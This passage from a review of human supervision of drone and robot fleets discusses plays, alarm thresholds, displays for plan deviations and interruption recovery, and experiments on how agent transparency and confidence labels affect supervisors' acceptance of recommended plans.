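| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

As the number of drones increased, the pilots still understood the mission fairly well but lost track of individual aircraft, mostly as the fleet grew from 5 to 10. The questions about drone status probably also became harder, because pilots had more navigation faults to remember with larger fleets.

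Points per drone may have dropped because the 15 drones were running out of points to inspect, rather than because the pilots managed them badly. The buildings had only 532 inspection points, so 15 drones could average no more than 35.5 each if every point counted once. On that assumption, the pilots covered about 90% of the points with 15 drones, compared with 72% with 10 and 37% with 5.

Xu and colleagues conclude that 5 to 10 drones is a practical range for FleetScape, far fewer than the hundred robots in the CCAST exercise. But the two studies measured different things. Xu and colleagues tested what the pilots knew about their drones, whereas Adams and colleagues measured the commanders' workload but not their knowledge. The commanders had trouble counting active robots, so they might have scored poorly on the test the pilots took.

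The comparison suggests how plays could help. Two of the six FleetScape pilots asked for a way to group drones, for example by the building they were inspecting, and to monitor and control each group as a unit. A CCAST tactic already does this. But with so few pilots and no comparison interface, the study cannot show that grouping would have improved the pilots' awareness.

### Are plays too limiting?

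Designers must write plays in advance and cannot foresee everything, which supports Clare's doubt about using plays in fast-changing missions. The usual reply is that the supervisor can edit and constrain a play. Experience with CCAST supports this reply for only some kinds of change.

Editing works well when the event changes a detail that the play already includes. If the intruder at the fuel store moves to another building, the supervisor can call the same play with a new target. If a drone is needed elsewhere, the supervisor can specify a different one for the play. CCAST commanders also filled gaps in the first survey by drawing a new area on the model and calling the survey tactic again.

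It works less well when the event changes the order or purpose of the tasks. The CCAST mission plan linked tactics in a fixed structure, and one commander said there was no real way to amend it as new intelligence arrived. He could decide when to start a phase and call extra tactics alongside it, but he could not rearrange the plan. The plan was therefore most useful early in the mission, before the swarm had found anything.

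Some events did not fit any high-level tactic. To neutralise certain tags, a commander had to place a ground robot within about two feet of a chosen spot and allow for errors in its reported position. Walker and colleagues found that late in a mission, after failures had accumulated, commanders often went back to directing individual robots, sometimes waypoint by waypoint.

This fallback lets the supervisor do things the plays don't cover, but it becomes too slow as the fleet grows. If each command takes 10 seconds, redirecting five drones takes less than a minute, but redirecting 60 takes 10 minutes. The batteries of CCAST's drones lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. Some of the FleetScape pilots rerouted drones by hand when they had five, but with 15 they relied more on the autopilot and stepped in mainly when something went wrong.

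A few simple plays can cover many events that nobody foresaw. CCAST had tactics for stopping, returning to the launch area, going to a given place and "nudging" a blocked robot, which moved it a short way before it looked for a new route. The designer does not have to predict why a robot will need to stop or move. A supervisor could use these tactics to make the robots safe before deciding what to do next.

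The CCAST team also built new tactics from existing ones during an exercise, as it learned what the missions required. This made the set of plays more flexible between sessions, but it did not help a commander who needed a new tactic mid-mission.

The IMPACT evaluation does not settle the argument, because the designers had first studied the work of base defence experts and vehicle operators, so the plays probably suited the tasks participants received. A fairer test of Clare's objection would give supervisors events the designers had not planned for, and compare plays against changeable priorities like those in OPS-USERS. It would also have to measure how long supervisors took to realise that no play fitted, since a supervisor may keep editing an unsuitable play while the time to act runs out.

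## Displays that show a plan going wrong

Supervisors have to notice that a plan is failing before they can edit or replace it. In 2012, Cook and Smallman interviewed 27 specialists about what they look for. Of these, 22 had controlled unmanned vehicles, 19 had operated the vehicles' sensors and 11 had commanded missions, and many had held more than one role.

### What operators have to detect

The first six specialists helped refine a list of tasks, which covered problems with the vehicle, its surroundings, its sensors, the crew and the mission. For example, an engine reading can leave its normal range, an obstacle can appear on the route, or the pictures can become too poor to satisfy the customer who ordered them. Operators watched for signs that picture quality was dropping, because they usually aimed to keep it above a certain level rather than get the best possible pictures.

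The 13 specialists who divided the tasks between people and software came from a commercial drone company. They used a five-step scale, which works like this for detecting vehicle faults:

1. The operator watches all the readings.
2. The software reports every abnormal reading, and the operator decides which ones matter.
3. The software picks out some abnormal readings, and the operator approves or dismisses each one.
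4. The software decides which readings matter, and the operator has a limited time to dismiss them.
5. The software decides, and the operator cannot review the decision.

The third and fourth steps apply management by consent and management by exception to alerts instead of plans.

The specialists put nearly all of today's tasks on the first step of the scale, including everything a mission commander does. For the future, they spread the tasks across the whole scale, but wanted people to stay more involved in the mission commander's tasks and in critical events. Their answers may partly reflect the interviewers' briefing, which said that a human supervisor would always be essential and that automation should assist people, not replace them.

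The specialists' complaints about existing equipment are stronger evidence, because they came from daily experience. Alerts gave little information, had no order of priority and did not reflect the context, although the system often already had the data needed to interpret them. Colours had different meanings on different displays. One pilot trainer said that 90% of training seemed to be about working around the system.

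Eight Air Force trainers also said they would want better software to show the type and severity of a problem immediately, but would be willing to look up details such as its exact duration.

### Turning a plan into a set of checks

Software can report a deviation only if someone has defined what the plan predicts and how much error is acceptable. *Visualization Methods for Communicating Unmanned Vehicle Plan Status* (Behymer, Ruff and colleagues, 2015) describes such a scheme, developed for IMPACT. Each quantity has a priority and is in a normal, warning or error state. The display also shows whether the value is too high or too low.

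For example, a drone might have to fly to a bridge, film it for 20 minutes and return. The designer could set these limits:

| Quantity | Priority | Expected | Normal | Warning | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel left on return | 1 | 25% | 20% or more | 15% to 20% | Under 15% |
| Arrival | 2 | Minute 10 | Minute 9 to 11 | Up to a minute outside this range | More than a minute outside |
| Chance of detecting a person | 3 | 90% | 80% or more | 60% to 80% | Under 60% |
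| Filming time | 4 | 20 minutes | 18 minutes or more | 15 to 18 minutes | Under 15 minutes |

Arriving early counts as a deviation here because another drone is using the airspace until minute 9. The 20% fuel limit might be the fuel the drone needs to reach a second airfield if the first one closes. A 10% tolerance for every quantity would be easier to program, but it would not reflect the consequences of each deviation.

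Two deviations from a plan may together suggest a remedy. Behymer and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that will arrive slightly early but is much less likely than planned to detect its target. The supervisor could send it closer to the target, or use it to photograph something else on the way.

The expected values must also change when the plan does. The Reaper's altitude alert can mislead pilots because it still compares the aircraft's altitude with the assigned altitude in speed-first mode. If the software accounted for the mode, it could withhold the alert or tell the pilot that the aircraft would correct itself.

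### Reading pie charts and bar charts

Behymer and colleagues compared two ways of displaying these checks: a pie chart with a slice for each quantity and a bar chart with a bar for each. Higher-priority quantities had larger slices or wider bars. Both charts used green for normal, yellow for a warning and red for an error, and a brighter segment showed whether a value was too high or too low.

Twelve employees at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio each completed 192 trials, half with each chart. In each trial, they saw a chart of three, five or seven quantities and a question, such as what state the fuel was in or how many quantities had a warning or an error. When they were ready to answer, they clicked a button that replaced the chart with the possible answers.

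Participants answered 97% of the questions correctly, so speed was the useful comparison. They were significantly faster with the bars (p = 0.04). They took longest on questions that involved comparing the priorities of two quantities. They also took longer with seven quantities than with three, although the difference was not significant when they had to count problems (p = 0.080).

The test measured how quickly people could read a chart, not whether they would notice a problem. The charts did not change, and each question told participants where to look or what to look for. A supervisor with a dozen vehicles has to notice that a bar has turned red while working on something else.

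Problems were also much more common than they would be on most missions, since each quantity had a 50% chance of being in a warning or error state. At that rate, fewer than one in a hundred charts with seven quantities would show a plan with nothing wrong. The results support using bars when a supervisor checks a plan, but they do not show which chart would draw attention to a rare fault.

### Showing future problems on a timeline

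A bar chart shows how far a quantity has deviated, but not when the deviation will matter. Timelines add this information by showing each vehicle's tasks in order. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises several Air Force experiments with timelines. Participants did about equally well with horizontal and vertical timelines, but mostly preferred horizontal ones. In another test, they answered questions best when the tasks moved at the faster of two speeds past a fixed line marking the present.

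The researchers then added a timeline to a simulated control station for four vehicles. Participants could assign a surveillance mission by dragging it onto a vehicle's bar. They did better with the timeline on all 12 types of task, and significantly better on eight. They also did better on tasks in other windows, and Ruff and Calhoun suggest that this is because the timeline left them more attention for other work.

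Ruff and Calhoun do not report how many people took part. The timeline also changed how participants gave commands. Without it, they mainly used the map and several other windows. Some of the improvement may have come from more convenient controls, so the experiment does not show how much the timeline helped people notice problems.

*Decision Support Design for Workload Mitigation in Human Supervisory Control* (Brzezinski and Cummings, 2006) describes a timeline in the MAUVE simulator that was designed to show problems in advance. A small black box marked when each aircraft would reach its target. If the box appeared after the target's time window, or too close to the window's end for the aircraft to arm and fire, the supervisor could see that the aircraft would be late. Dashed outlines marked targets that would need attention at the same time.

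The StarVis display summarised these problems as a shape for each aircraft, which was a plain grey rectangle if there were none. Triangles grew from the left side for late arrivals and from the right side for clashes. A triangle's position showed the targets' priority, and its height showed how many targets were involved. A supervisor could therefore compare four aircraft without reading every entry on the timeline.

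Participants who prevented more late arrivals tended to score higher (r = 0.55), while those who removed more clashes tended to score lower (r = −0.37). The first correlation partly reflects the scoring, because an aircraft that arrives late can miss its target and lose the points. The second suggests that participants were right to leave some clashes alone. StarVis distinguished the two kinds of problem, but its triangles did not show that lateness usually mattered more.

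### Catching up after an interruption

Even a clear display cannot help a supervisor who is looking elsewhere. In *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, Smallman and St. John (2005) point out that most displays show only the current situation, so a supervisor who returns from an interruption has to work out what has changed.

St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005), in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, compared several ways of helping people recover from interruptions. Their 35 participants watched about 50 aircraft on a map and reported important changes, such as an aircraft descending suddenly or turning towards their ship. Each 15-minute session had about 36 such changes and five interruptions, each lasting either 30 seconds or two minutes. During an interruption, the screen went blank but the aircraft kept moving.

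| Aid | What it provided | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| None | The current map and aircraft data | Slow responses and many missed changes |
| Replay | The missed period at 20 times normal speed | About as many missed changes as with no aid |
| Replay with markers | The same replay, with red triangles on aircraft that changed | Fewer missed changes than with plain replay |
| Markers only | Red triangles that stayed until participants reported the change | Few missed changes, but the most errors |
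| Change list | The time, aircraft and type of each change, linked to the map | No missed changes, the fewest errors and the fastest responses |

People with the change list responded 57% faster than those with no aid. The markers showed which aircraft had changed but not how, so participants often had to guess.

The poor results with replay are more surprising. People with plain replay took an average of 32 seconds to report each change that happened during an interruption, compared with 23 seconds for people with no aid. Those with replay also missed about half of these changes. In an analysis that separated easy and difficult changes, plain replay was significantly slower than every other condition, including no aid. Watching the replay took time, and participants still had to spot one change among dozens of moving symbols.

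They still used it more than 30 times per session, with no decline over the three sessions. People's enthusiasm for a display is therefore weak evidence that it helps them.

The experiment favored the change list because the simulation could identify every important change and the list described each one in the terms participants needed for their reports. In practice, software would miss some changes and list others that do not matter. Some participants also came from the company that was developing the list.

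In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006) also asked participants to decide what to do about the changes. Nine students supervised four simulated aircraft for 35 minutes. They left six times, for about two minutes each, to find places on an online map in another room. When they returned, they had to report what had happened and revise the plan if necessary.

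Some students had a timeline with an icon for each past event, and could click an icon to see the map as it was at that moment. Others had the same timeline and could also replay a chosen period at about ten times normal speed. The rest had neither aid, though everyone could read a message history that showed critical events in red.

Past events could affect the choice of plan. In one case, a threat area appeared on an aircraft's route and moved south while the student was away. The student could route the aircraft around it to the north or south, but north was better because the threat was still moving south. The current map showed the threat's position but not its direction of movement.

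Students with either aid reported 90% of the events, compared with 75% for those without. This difference was only a trend, and the aids did not significantly change how quickly students recovered from interruptions (p = 0.632). Scott and colleagues say the aids significantly improved the accuracy of simple decisions, but the p-value was 0.102, above even their lenient threshold of 0.1. The aids showed no sign of a benefit in complex situations like the moving threat (p = 0.816). With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a useful effect.

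In their comments, several students said the timeline was cluttered. They relied on the threat and target icons to revise the plan, and used the aircraft status icons only to complete their reports. Scott and colleagues recommend showing only events that relate to the mission's goals, and showing more clearly how past events affect the current situation.

### How early should an alarm sound?

Designers also have to decide how large a deviation must be to trigger an alarm. Suppose a fleet of drones makes 1,020 similar flights. On 20 of these, a motor gradually loses power, and the drone's forecast delay grows by 10 seconds every minute. The supervisor can send a replacement up to 8 minutes after the power loss starts.

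On the other 1,000 flights, the drone arrives on time, so any alarm is false. Gusts may temporarily raise the forecast delay, which reaches 30 seconds on 300 of these flights, 60 seconds on 100, 90 seconds on 20 and 120 seconds on five.

| Alarm threshold | When the alarm sounds on a failing flight | Time left to send a replacement | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
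| 30 seconds | Minute 3 | 5 minutes | 300 | 1 in 16 |
| 60 seconds | Minute 6 | 2 minutes | 100 | 1 in 6 |
| 90 seconds | Minute 9 | None | 20 | 1 in 2 |
| 120 seconds | Minute 12 | None | 5 | 4 in 5 |

The alarm is most reliable with a threshold of 120 seconds, when four out of five alarms are real. But this threshold is useless here because the alarms all come at least 4 minutes too late.

The choice between 30 and 60 seconds depends on how quickly the supervisor can respond. If checking the alarm and sending a replacement takes 90 seconds, a supervisor who responds immediately can use the 60-second threshold. A supervisor who might be busy for three minutes before checking the alarm needs the 30-second threshold, even though it causes three times as many false alarms.

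A supervisor gets more false alarms as the fleet grows. With 12 drones making half-hour flights, a supervisor oversees 24 flights an hour. The 30-second threshold would produce about seven false alarms an hour, but only one real alarm every two hours. After dismissing so many false alarms, the supervisor might dismiss a real one too.

Checking more quantities also produces more false alarms. If the software checks five quantities, and each independently causes a false alarm on 10% of flights, 41% of flights will have at least one.

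Waiting briefly before sounding the alarm can improve it. Suppose the alarm sounds only if the forecast delay stays at 30 seconds or more for a full minute, and two thirds of the gusts that cause such a delay die down sooner. False alarms would fall from 300 to 100, as few as with the 60-second threshold, but the supervisor would have 4 minutes to send a replacement instead of the 2 minutes that threshold allows.

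Designers could also use two warning levels. The display might silently turn yellow at 30 seconds, then turn red and sound an alarm at 60. The yellow warning would give supervisors more time, but only if they happened to look at the display.

Cook and Smallman favour displays that show trends. A single reading of a 40-second delay could come from a gust or a failing motor. A graph would show whether the delay had jumped or had been rising for four minutes. Their interviews informed prototypes of such displays but did not test them.

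### Disruptions that no threshold catches

Thresholds detect when a vehicle departs from its plan, but not when the plan itself is no longer right. Suppose the drone at the bridge is there to watch for people who might attack a convoy, and commanders send the convoy by another road. Every bar stays green because the drone arrives on time with enough fuel and a working camera, even though the convoy no longer needs it there.

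A goal can also become pointless without any new orders. If a missing person walks home, a drone can go on searching the hills exactly as planned, and a threshold would not reveal the problem. A threshold also would not reveal that another drone had become available to do the job with less fuel, because nothing would be wrong with the original plan.

Other failures go undetected because the software relies on the same mistaken information as the drone. When the DroneResponse drone mistook a ball for a person, it could have tracked the ball perfectly, and checks on its speed, battery and distance from the target would all have passed.

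Software misses some failures only because its designer chose the wrong quantities to check. If the drone arrives at the bridge one minute late and has to leave two minutes early, both deviations may be within their limits. But the drone will film for only 17 minutes, below the 18-minute minimum. Checking filming time, rather than only arrival and departure, will catch this problem.

Recording the reason for a plan would help supervisors notice when changed orders affect it. If the software stores "protect the convoy" with the filming task, it can flag the task when a message changes the convoy's route. This works only if the message reaches the software in a form it can match to the task. If a commander tells the supervisor about the new route by telephone, the supervisor has to work out that the filming task is affected.

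A list of changes could help a supervisor after an interruption by showing new orders alongside changes to the vehicles. For example, the supervisor would see that a convoy had a new route, but would still need to know which drones were protecting it.

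## Choosing between two plans proposed by an agent

When a plan fails, the planner may have several replacements ready and recommend one, and the supervisor must decide whether to follow the advice. Researchers have studied a simplified version of this decision. The planner, which they call an agent, recommends plan A and offers plan B as the alternative, and its recommendation is sometimes wrong. Most of the experiments vary how much of the agent's reasoning the supervisor can see.

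### One plan at three levels of transparency

Many of these experiments use a model from the US Army Research Laboratory that divides transparency into three levels. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) based these on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, which are perception, comprehension and projection. Level 1 shows the agent's current state, goal and intended actions. Level 2 adds the agent's reasons, including constraints such as fuel. Level 3 adds the results the agent predicts and how uncertain they are. Some later experimenters treated uncertainty as a separate addition.

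In the two-drone case, the planner might recommend at minute 4 that the second drone leave its patrol (plan A). Under plan B, the first drone would raise its airspeed to 23 metres per second and arrive 20 seconds before the deadline, despite the headwind. The display could show plan A like this:

| Level | What the supervisor sees about plan A |
|---|---|
| 1: state and actions | Goal: pictures of the building by minute 11. The second drone leaves its patrol now and flies 9 km to the building. |
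| 2: reasons | The first drone has a headwind and the second has a tailwind. Plan B would drain the first drone's battery faster. |
| 3: predicted results | Arrival at minute 10, one minute early. No patrol for 15 minutes. |
| Uncertainty | The tailwind reading is 20 minutes old. In calm air, the drone would arrive half a minute late. |

Each line could give the supervisor a different reason to reject the plan. Level 1 would show that the planner had the wrong building. The reasons at level 2 do not include the patrol's purpose, so a supervisor who has just heard that it protects a convoy can tell that the planner has left this out. The last line favours plan B, because the first drone will arrive on time whether or not its headwind continues.

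Unlike Endsley, Chen and colleagues do not require their levels to build on each other. They suggest that a supervisor in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its predicted result. They also expected extra information to raise workload, and looked for ways to make that information quicker to read. In one design they describe, a vehicle's icon is larger if it can arrive sooner and fainter if it is less suitable for the task. A supervisor could then see from a large, faint icon why the agent had passed over the nearest drone.

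Their proposals for the IMPACT control station also cover lost links. The map would mark where contact ended, where the vehicle was going, and the route it was programmed to follow without a link. With a shared display of this kind, the crew and the controllers at Nogales might have realized their mistake.

Uncertainty is harder to display well. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise in the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks small, although the odds improve about fivefold, from 19:1 to 99:1. Wording can also affect the choice, because people tend to take more risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. A "10% chance of missing the pictures" may therefore lead to a different decision from a "90% chance of getting them". Chen and colleagues recommend that military displays give the chance of success.

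### Correct acceptance and correct rejection

A supervisor can be right by accepting a good recommendation or by rejecting a bad one. A display that makes supervisors better at one can make them worse at the other, so experimenters need to report both. For example, an agent might make 40 recommendations with each of two displays, 25 of them right and 15 wrong.

| Supervisor's decisions | Old display | New display |
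|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 20 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 9 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Correct decisions | 29 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| Recommendations accepted, right or wrong | 26 | 34 |

With the new display, the supervisor follows the agent more often and would probably report trusting it more, but doesn't make correct decisions any more often. If accepting a bad plan does three times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the total harm rises from 23 units to 31.

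The aim is calibrated trust, meaning that supervisors' trust in the agent matches its reliability. Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because a display that reveals an unreliable agent should make people trust it less. A rise in trust is therefore not evidence of better supervision. A questionnaire at the end of a session cannot measure calibration, because it gives a single rating for good and bad advice together.

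### Right in five missions out of eight

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), college students directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, an agent proposed two plans, a first choice and a second choice. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as new intelligence or the commander's intentions.

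Participants could learn what the agent had missed. They received four messages before each mission, two of them relevant, according to *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department. To reject a bad plan, they had to remember the right message and see that the plan did not fit it.

The simplest display showed only the basic plan, such as "A1 sector search on friendly boat". The next added text and a wheel-shaped chart to show how factors such as speed and coverage had affected the recommendation. The most detailed display also showed uncertainty. For instance, it might warn that fog could affect a vehicle's speed by an unknown amount and make that vehicle's icon partly transparent.

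| Measure | Result with more transparency |
|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | About 76% with the basic plan, 87% with reasons and 89% with uncertainty as well |
| Correct rejection | Best with the most detailed display |
| Trust | Increased |
| Workload | No increase |
| Response time | No increase |

The reasons produced almost all the gain in correct acceptance, since the difference between 87% and 89% was not significant. But a participant could score 100% on this measure by accepting every recommendation, and would then choose the wrong plan in three out of eight missions. The result for correct rejection, reported in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of this line of research, is therefore more important. It suggests that participants had become better at judging the plans as well as more willing to agree.

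However, the experiment measured rejection fairly coarsely. Each participant saw only three wrong recommendations per display, so failing to reject one lowered that person's rejection rate by 33 percentage points.

Bhaskara notes that trust rose only when the display included uncertainty. The 2018 review suggests that people may trust an agent more when they can see that it recognises its own limits. But *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which covers two studies, found that adding uncertainty did not raise trust any further.

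### A replication with slower responses

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, repeated the experiment with a redesigned display. More transparency again improved performance and the calibration of trust without significantly increasing workload, but this time participants took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read. Stowers and colleagues describe the delay as minor, which is reasonable for a supervisor with several minutes to spare. In the two-drone case, however, 15 seconds of extra reading would take up a quarter of the available time.

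Accounts of the displays differ, so it is hard to tell what caused the improvement. According to the journal article's summary, the simplest display showed only the vehicles and proposed routes, the next added reasons, and the last added uncertainty. In the 2018 review's description, the simplest display already included reasons, the next added predictions, and the last added uncertainty. Reasons could explain much of the gain if the article is right, as they did in the study by Mercado and colleagues, but if the review is right, the gain must have come from predictions, uncertainty or both.

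Findings on usability also conflict. Bhaskara reports that participants in an early version of this work rated the display as less usable when it included uncertainty, whereas Mercado and colleagues found the opposite. The results show that more information helped people choose, but not that every added line was useful enough to display.

### Higher trust with worse choices

Two experiments with an agent called RoboLeader show that trust ratings can be misleading. Participants guided a convoy through a simulated town while carrying out other tasks, and RoboLeader sometimes recommended changing the route. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third saw the reason and how old the information was, such as one hour.

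In the first experiment, participants knew little about the new route. According to the 2018 review, those who saw only the agent's reason chose better routes and were less likely to follow the agent complacently than those who saw no reason. Those who also saw the age of the information did not get this benefit. Both of the other groups made worse choices than the reason-only group but reported more trust in the agent, so choosing a display by trust ratings would have ruled out the best one.

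The age of a fog report is hard to interpret because fog that was dense an hour ago may have cleared since. The display for the two drones partly avoids this problem by showing what would happen if the old wind reading were wrong.

In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. When given the agent's reasons, those who had rated themselves as less prone to complacency did better than those who had rated themselves as more prone to it. The reasons seemed to harm the more complacency-prone group more than they helped anyone, so the same display may not suit every supervisor.

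### Two hundred missions with an imperfect adviser

A larger experiment gave each participant many more wrong recommendations to catch. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles in each of 200 missions. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it. Each factor had a percentage weight, and conditions such as rain could change a vehicle's scores. The agent, called the Recommender, was right 75% of the time. Participants had up to 25 seconds to decide, and learned after each mission whether they and the Recommender had been right.

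In half the missions, the display showed only the importance the Recommender assigned to each factor. In the other half, it also showed the vehicles' scores as bars, with a symbol for each condition the Recommender had included. If the Recommender had left out the rain, the rain symbol was missing from the bars but still visible on the map. Some correct recommendations also contained harmless errors, so rejecting every plan with a visible mistake would have meant rejecting some correct ones.

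| Average result | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time to make a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

All these differences were significant except the one in rejections of wrong recommendations. (One table in the paper appears to swap the two acceptance rates, but the separate figures for each group and the statistical tests agree with the direction given here.) Participants' trust rose, and they decided faster and found the work easier, but they caught almost no additional errors.

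Tatasciore and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate good judgement from a tendency to agree. They measured judgement as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of right recommendations accepted, F is the share of wrong ones accepted, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Average d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15. Agreeing more often would not by itself raise d′, because F would rise along with H, so the display did improve judgement. But participants also became more inclined to agree, so they accepted more of the good plans without rejecting more of the bad ones.

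The two results may differ because the agents made different kinds of error. In Mercado and colleagues' study, the agent was wrong because it lacked information that the participants had, so a list of its reasons could make the omission clear. In the 2024 experiment, participants had to compare the bars with the map to find a missing or miscalculated condition. They may have taken the tidy graph as a summary of the facts instead of checking it.

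Since 75% of recommendations were right, the rates in the table mean that participants made about 82.5% of decisions correctly with low transparency and 86.5% with high transparency. Both are better than the 75% they would have scored by always agreeing. But in 20 practice missions without the Recommender, they had chosen correctly about 83% of the time, so the low-transparency display seems to have made them faster but not more accurate. This comparison is rough because the practice missions came first and were few.

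Tatasciore and colleagues cite earlier studies with similar results. In two, transparency helped people accept good advice more than it helped them reject bad advice. In a third, from 2021, transparency made people less likely to reject bad advice and worsened their judgement.

### Showing how confident the planner is

About half the participants in the 2024 experiment also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the recommendations were right at exactly those rates. Participants who saw the labels used them, but overall they did no better than those who didn't see them.

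| Average result | "Somewhat" confident | "Highly" confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Time to make a correct decision | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |

Participants decided faster when the Recommender was highly confident than when it was somewhat confident, and they accepted more of its wrong recommendations (36% compared with 26%). The confidence label changed how readily they agreed, but it did not help them tell good plans from bad ones. The more detailed display did not protect them from confident mistakes either. A planner may be highly confident because it has missed an important fact, so a supervisor should not use the label to decide whether to check a plan.

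Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this with a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which confidence information reduced automation bias among pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by always rejecting it, and some did. The same strategy would fail with the Recommender, whose less confident advice was still right 60% of the time.

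Labels might also be more useful to busier people. In studies where graded alarms such as "potentially too high" and "too high" helped, participants had a second task to do at the same time. The students choosing between vehicles had only one task, and could check each plan regardless of its label.

### Ship navigators and other experts

van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, tested people who do this kind of work for a living. They asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system designed to avoid collisions and groundings.

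Tatasciore and colleagues list van de Merwe's 2024 work on navigation among studies of experts in realistic settings, which have generally found that transparency improves performance. They also cite it to warn designers to be careful with transparency when decisions are urgent. The navigators' task also differed from choosing between plan A and plan B. Comprehension is only part of good supervision, because a navigator may understand exactly why the system intends to turn and still overrule it too late.

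Tatasciore and colleagues also cite a 2023 meta-analysis and two narrative reviews that associate transparency with more accurate use of automation, without an increase in time or workload. But accuracy can improve without people catching more errors, as happened in their own experiment.

### When the planner is usually right

The agents in these experiments were wrong in 25% or 37.5% of missions, which is useful for collecting data but would be alarming in a working planner. With a more reliable planner, checking can do more harm than good. If r is the share of recommendations that are right, a supervisor who accepts a share h of the right ones and rejects a share c of the wrong ones makes this share of correct decisions:

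rh + (1 − r)c

A supervisor who accepts every recommendation makes the correct decision at rate r. Checking increases the number of correct decisions only if r is less than c / (c + 1 − h). With the rates for high transparency in the 2024 experiment (h = 0.91 and c = 0.73), this limit is about 89%. If the planner were right 99% of the time, a supervisor with these rates would reject about 89 good plans and catch about seven bad ones in every 1,000 recommendations. Checking would then be worthwhile only if accepting a bad plan did more than about 12 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That could easily be true of firing a weapon, but probably not of choosing which room to search next.

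How often a supervisor rejects good plans and accepts bad ones would also depend on how reliable the planner is. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, who told participants in advance how reliable the automation would be. Transparency helped people reject wrong advice when reliability was low, but they still tended to accept it when reliability was high. Supervisors of a very good planner would probably reject fewer good plans than the calculation assumes, and miss more of the rare bad ones. An experiment in which every fourth recommendation is wrong cannot show how many bad plans they would miss.

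The students also received more feedback than most supervisors do. They found out after every mission whether the Recommender had been right, and could adjust. In the two-drone case, a supervisor who rejects plan A may never learn whether the second drone would have arrived on time.

Time pressure was mild in the 2024 experiment, since participants used less than half of their 25 seconds on average. The options stayed the same while they decided, and each mission ended with their choice. A drone supervisor, however, has to keep watching the chosen plan, and the options can expire, as plan A does after a minute in the two-drone case.

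Finally, plan B was always right in the 2024 experiment when plan A was wrong, so rejecting a wrong recommendation guaranteed a good result. Chen and colleagues also allow for a supervisor who correctly overrules the agent but makes a change that is also wrong. If the second drone has a faulty camera and the first has too little battery to fly faster, both plans will fail. A supervisor who sees only the fault in plan A may then choose plan B, when the right response is to ask for a third plan or a later deadline.

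## Robots that display or explain their current plan

Many robots choose and replace their own actions from second to second without signaling to the supervisor that a decision is due, so the supervisor has to work out which plan is running. Designers can make this easier by having the robot display its current plan or give a reason when it changes plans.

A robot that displays or explains its plan may help people understand the plan better, trust the robot more, or intervene correctly more often. Improving one of these does not guarantee improving the others, so each needs to be measured separately. In *Robot transparency, trust and utility*, Wortham and Theodorou reviewed research on how transparency affects trust in a robot and the robot's usefulness, and found the relationship complex, especially outside industry.

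### Six priorities in a search robot

In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) tested a live display of the plan of R5, a cheap tracked robot that searches a space for people. A robot like this might search a collapsed building or check that nobody is shut in a cold store.

R5's plan is a tree with six main branches, called drives. Each drive is a possible goal with a priority and a condition that triggers it. When the condition holds, the planner runs the steps under that drive, but a drive with a higher priority can interrupt them.

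| Drive, highest priority first | What triggers it | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Enough time has passed and an obstacle is close | Shuts down for a fixed time to save its battery |
| Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current, perhaps because the robot is jammed | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | The robot is moving without scanning ahead | Starts scanning for obstacles |
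| Detect Human | A sensor picks up heat near an obstacle, some distance from the last person found | Moves and flashes coloured lights to make the person move |
| Emergency Avoid | Infrared sensors detect something very close | Backs away and turns towards the clearer side |
| Roam | The robot is awake | Drives around, steering clear of obstacles |

For example, R5 might be roaming when it senses heat beside a wall. Detect Human outranks Roam, so the robot stops exploring and flashes its lights. If it then jams against the wall, Protect Motors takes over. Sleep comes first in the list, but its priority starts very low and rises until the robot has slept. R5 sleeps only beside an obstacle because people could trip over a motionless robot in the middle of a floor.

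R5's planner sends a message over WiFi whenever part of the plan starts, succeeds or fails. The program ABOD3 draws the plan as a tree and highlights each part as the messages arrive. In the example, the highlight would move from Roam to Detect Human as the robot changed its behaviour. The researchers hid most of the lower branches, so observers saw little more than the six drives and which one was active.

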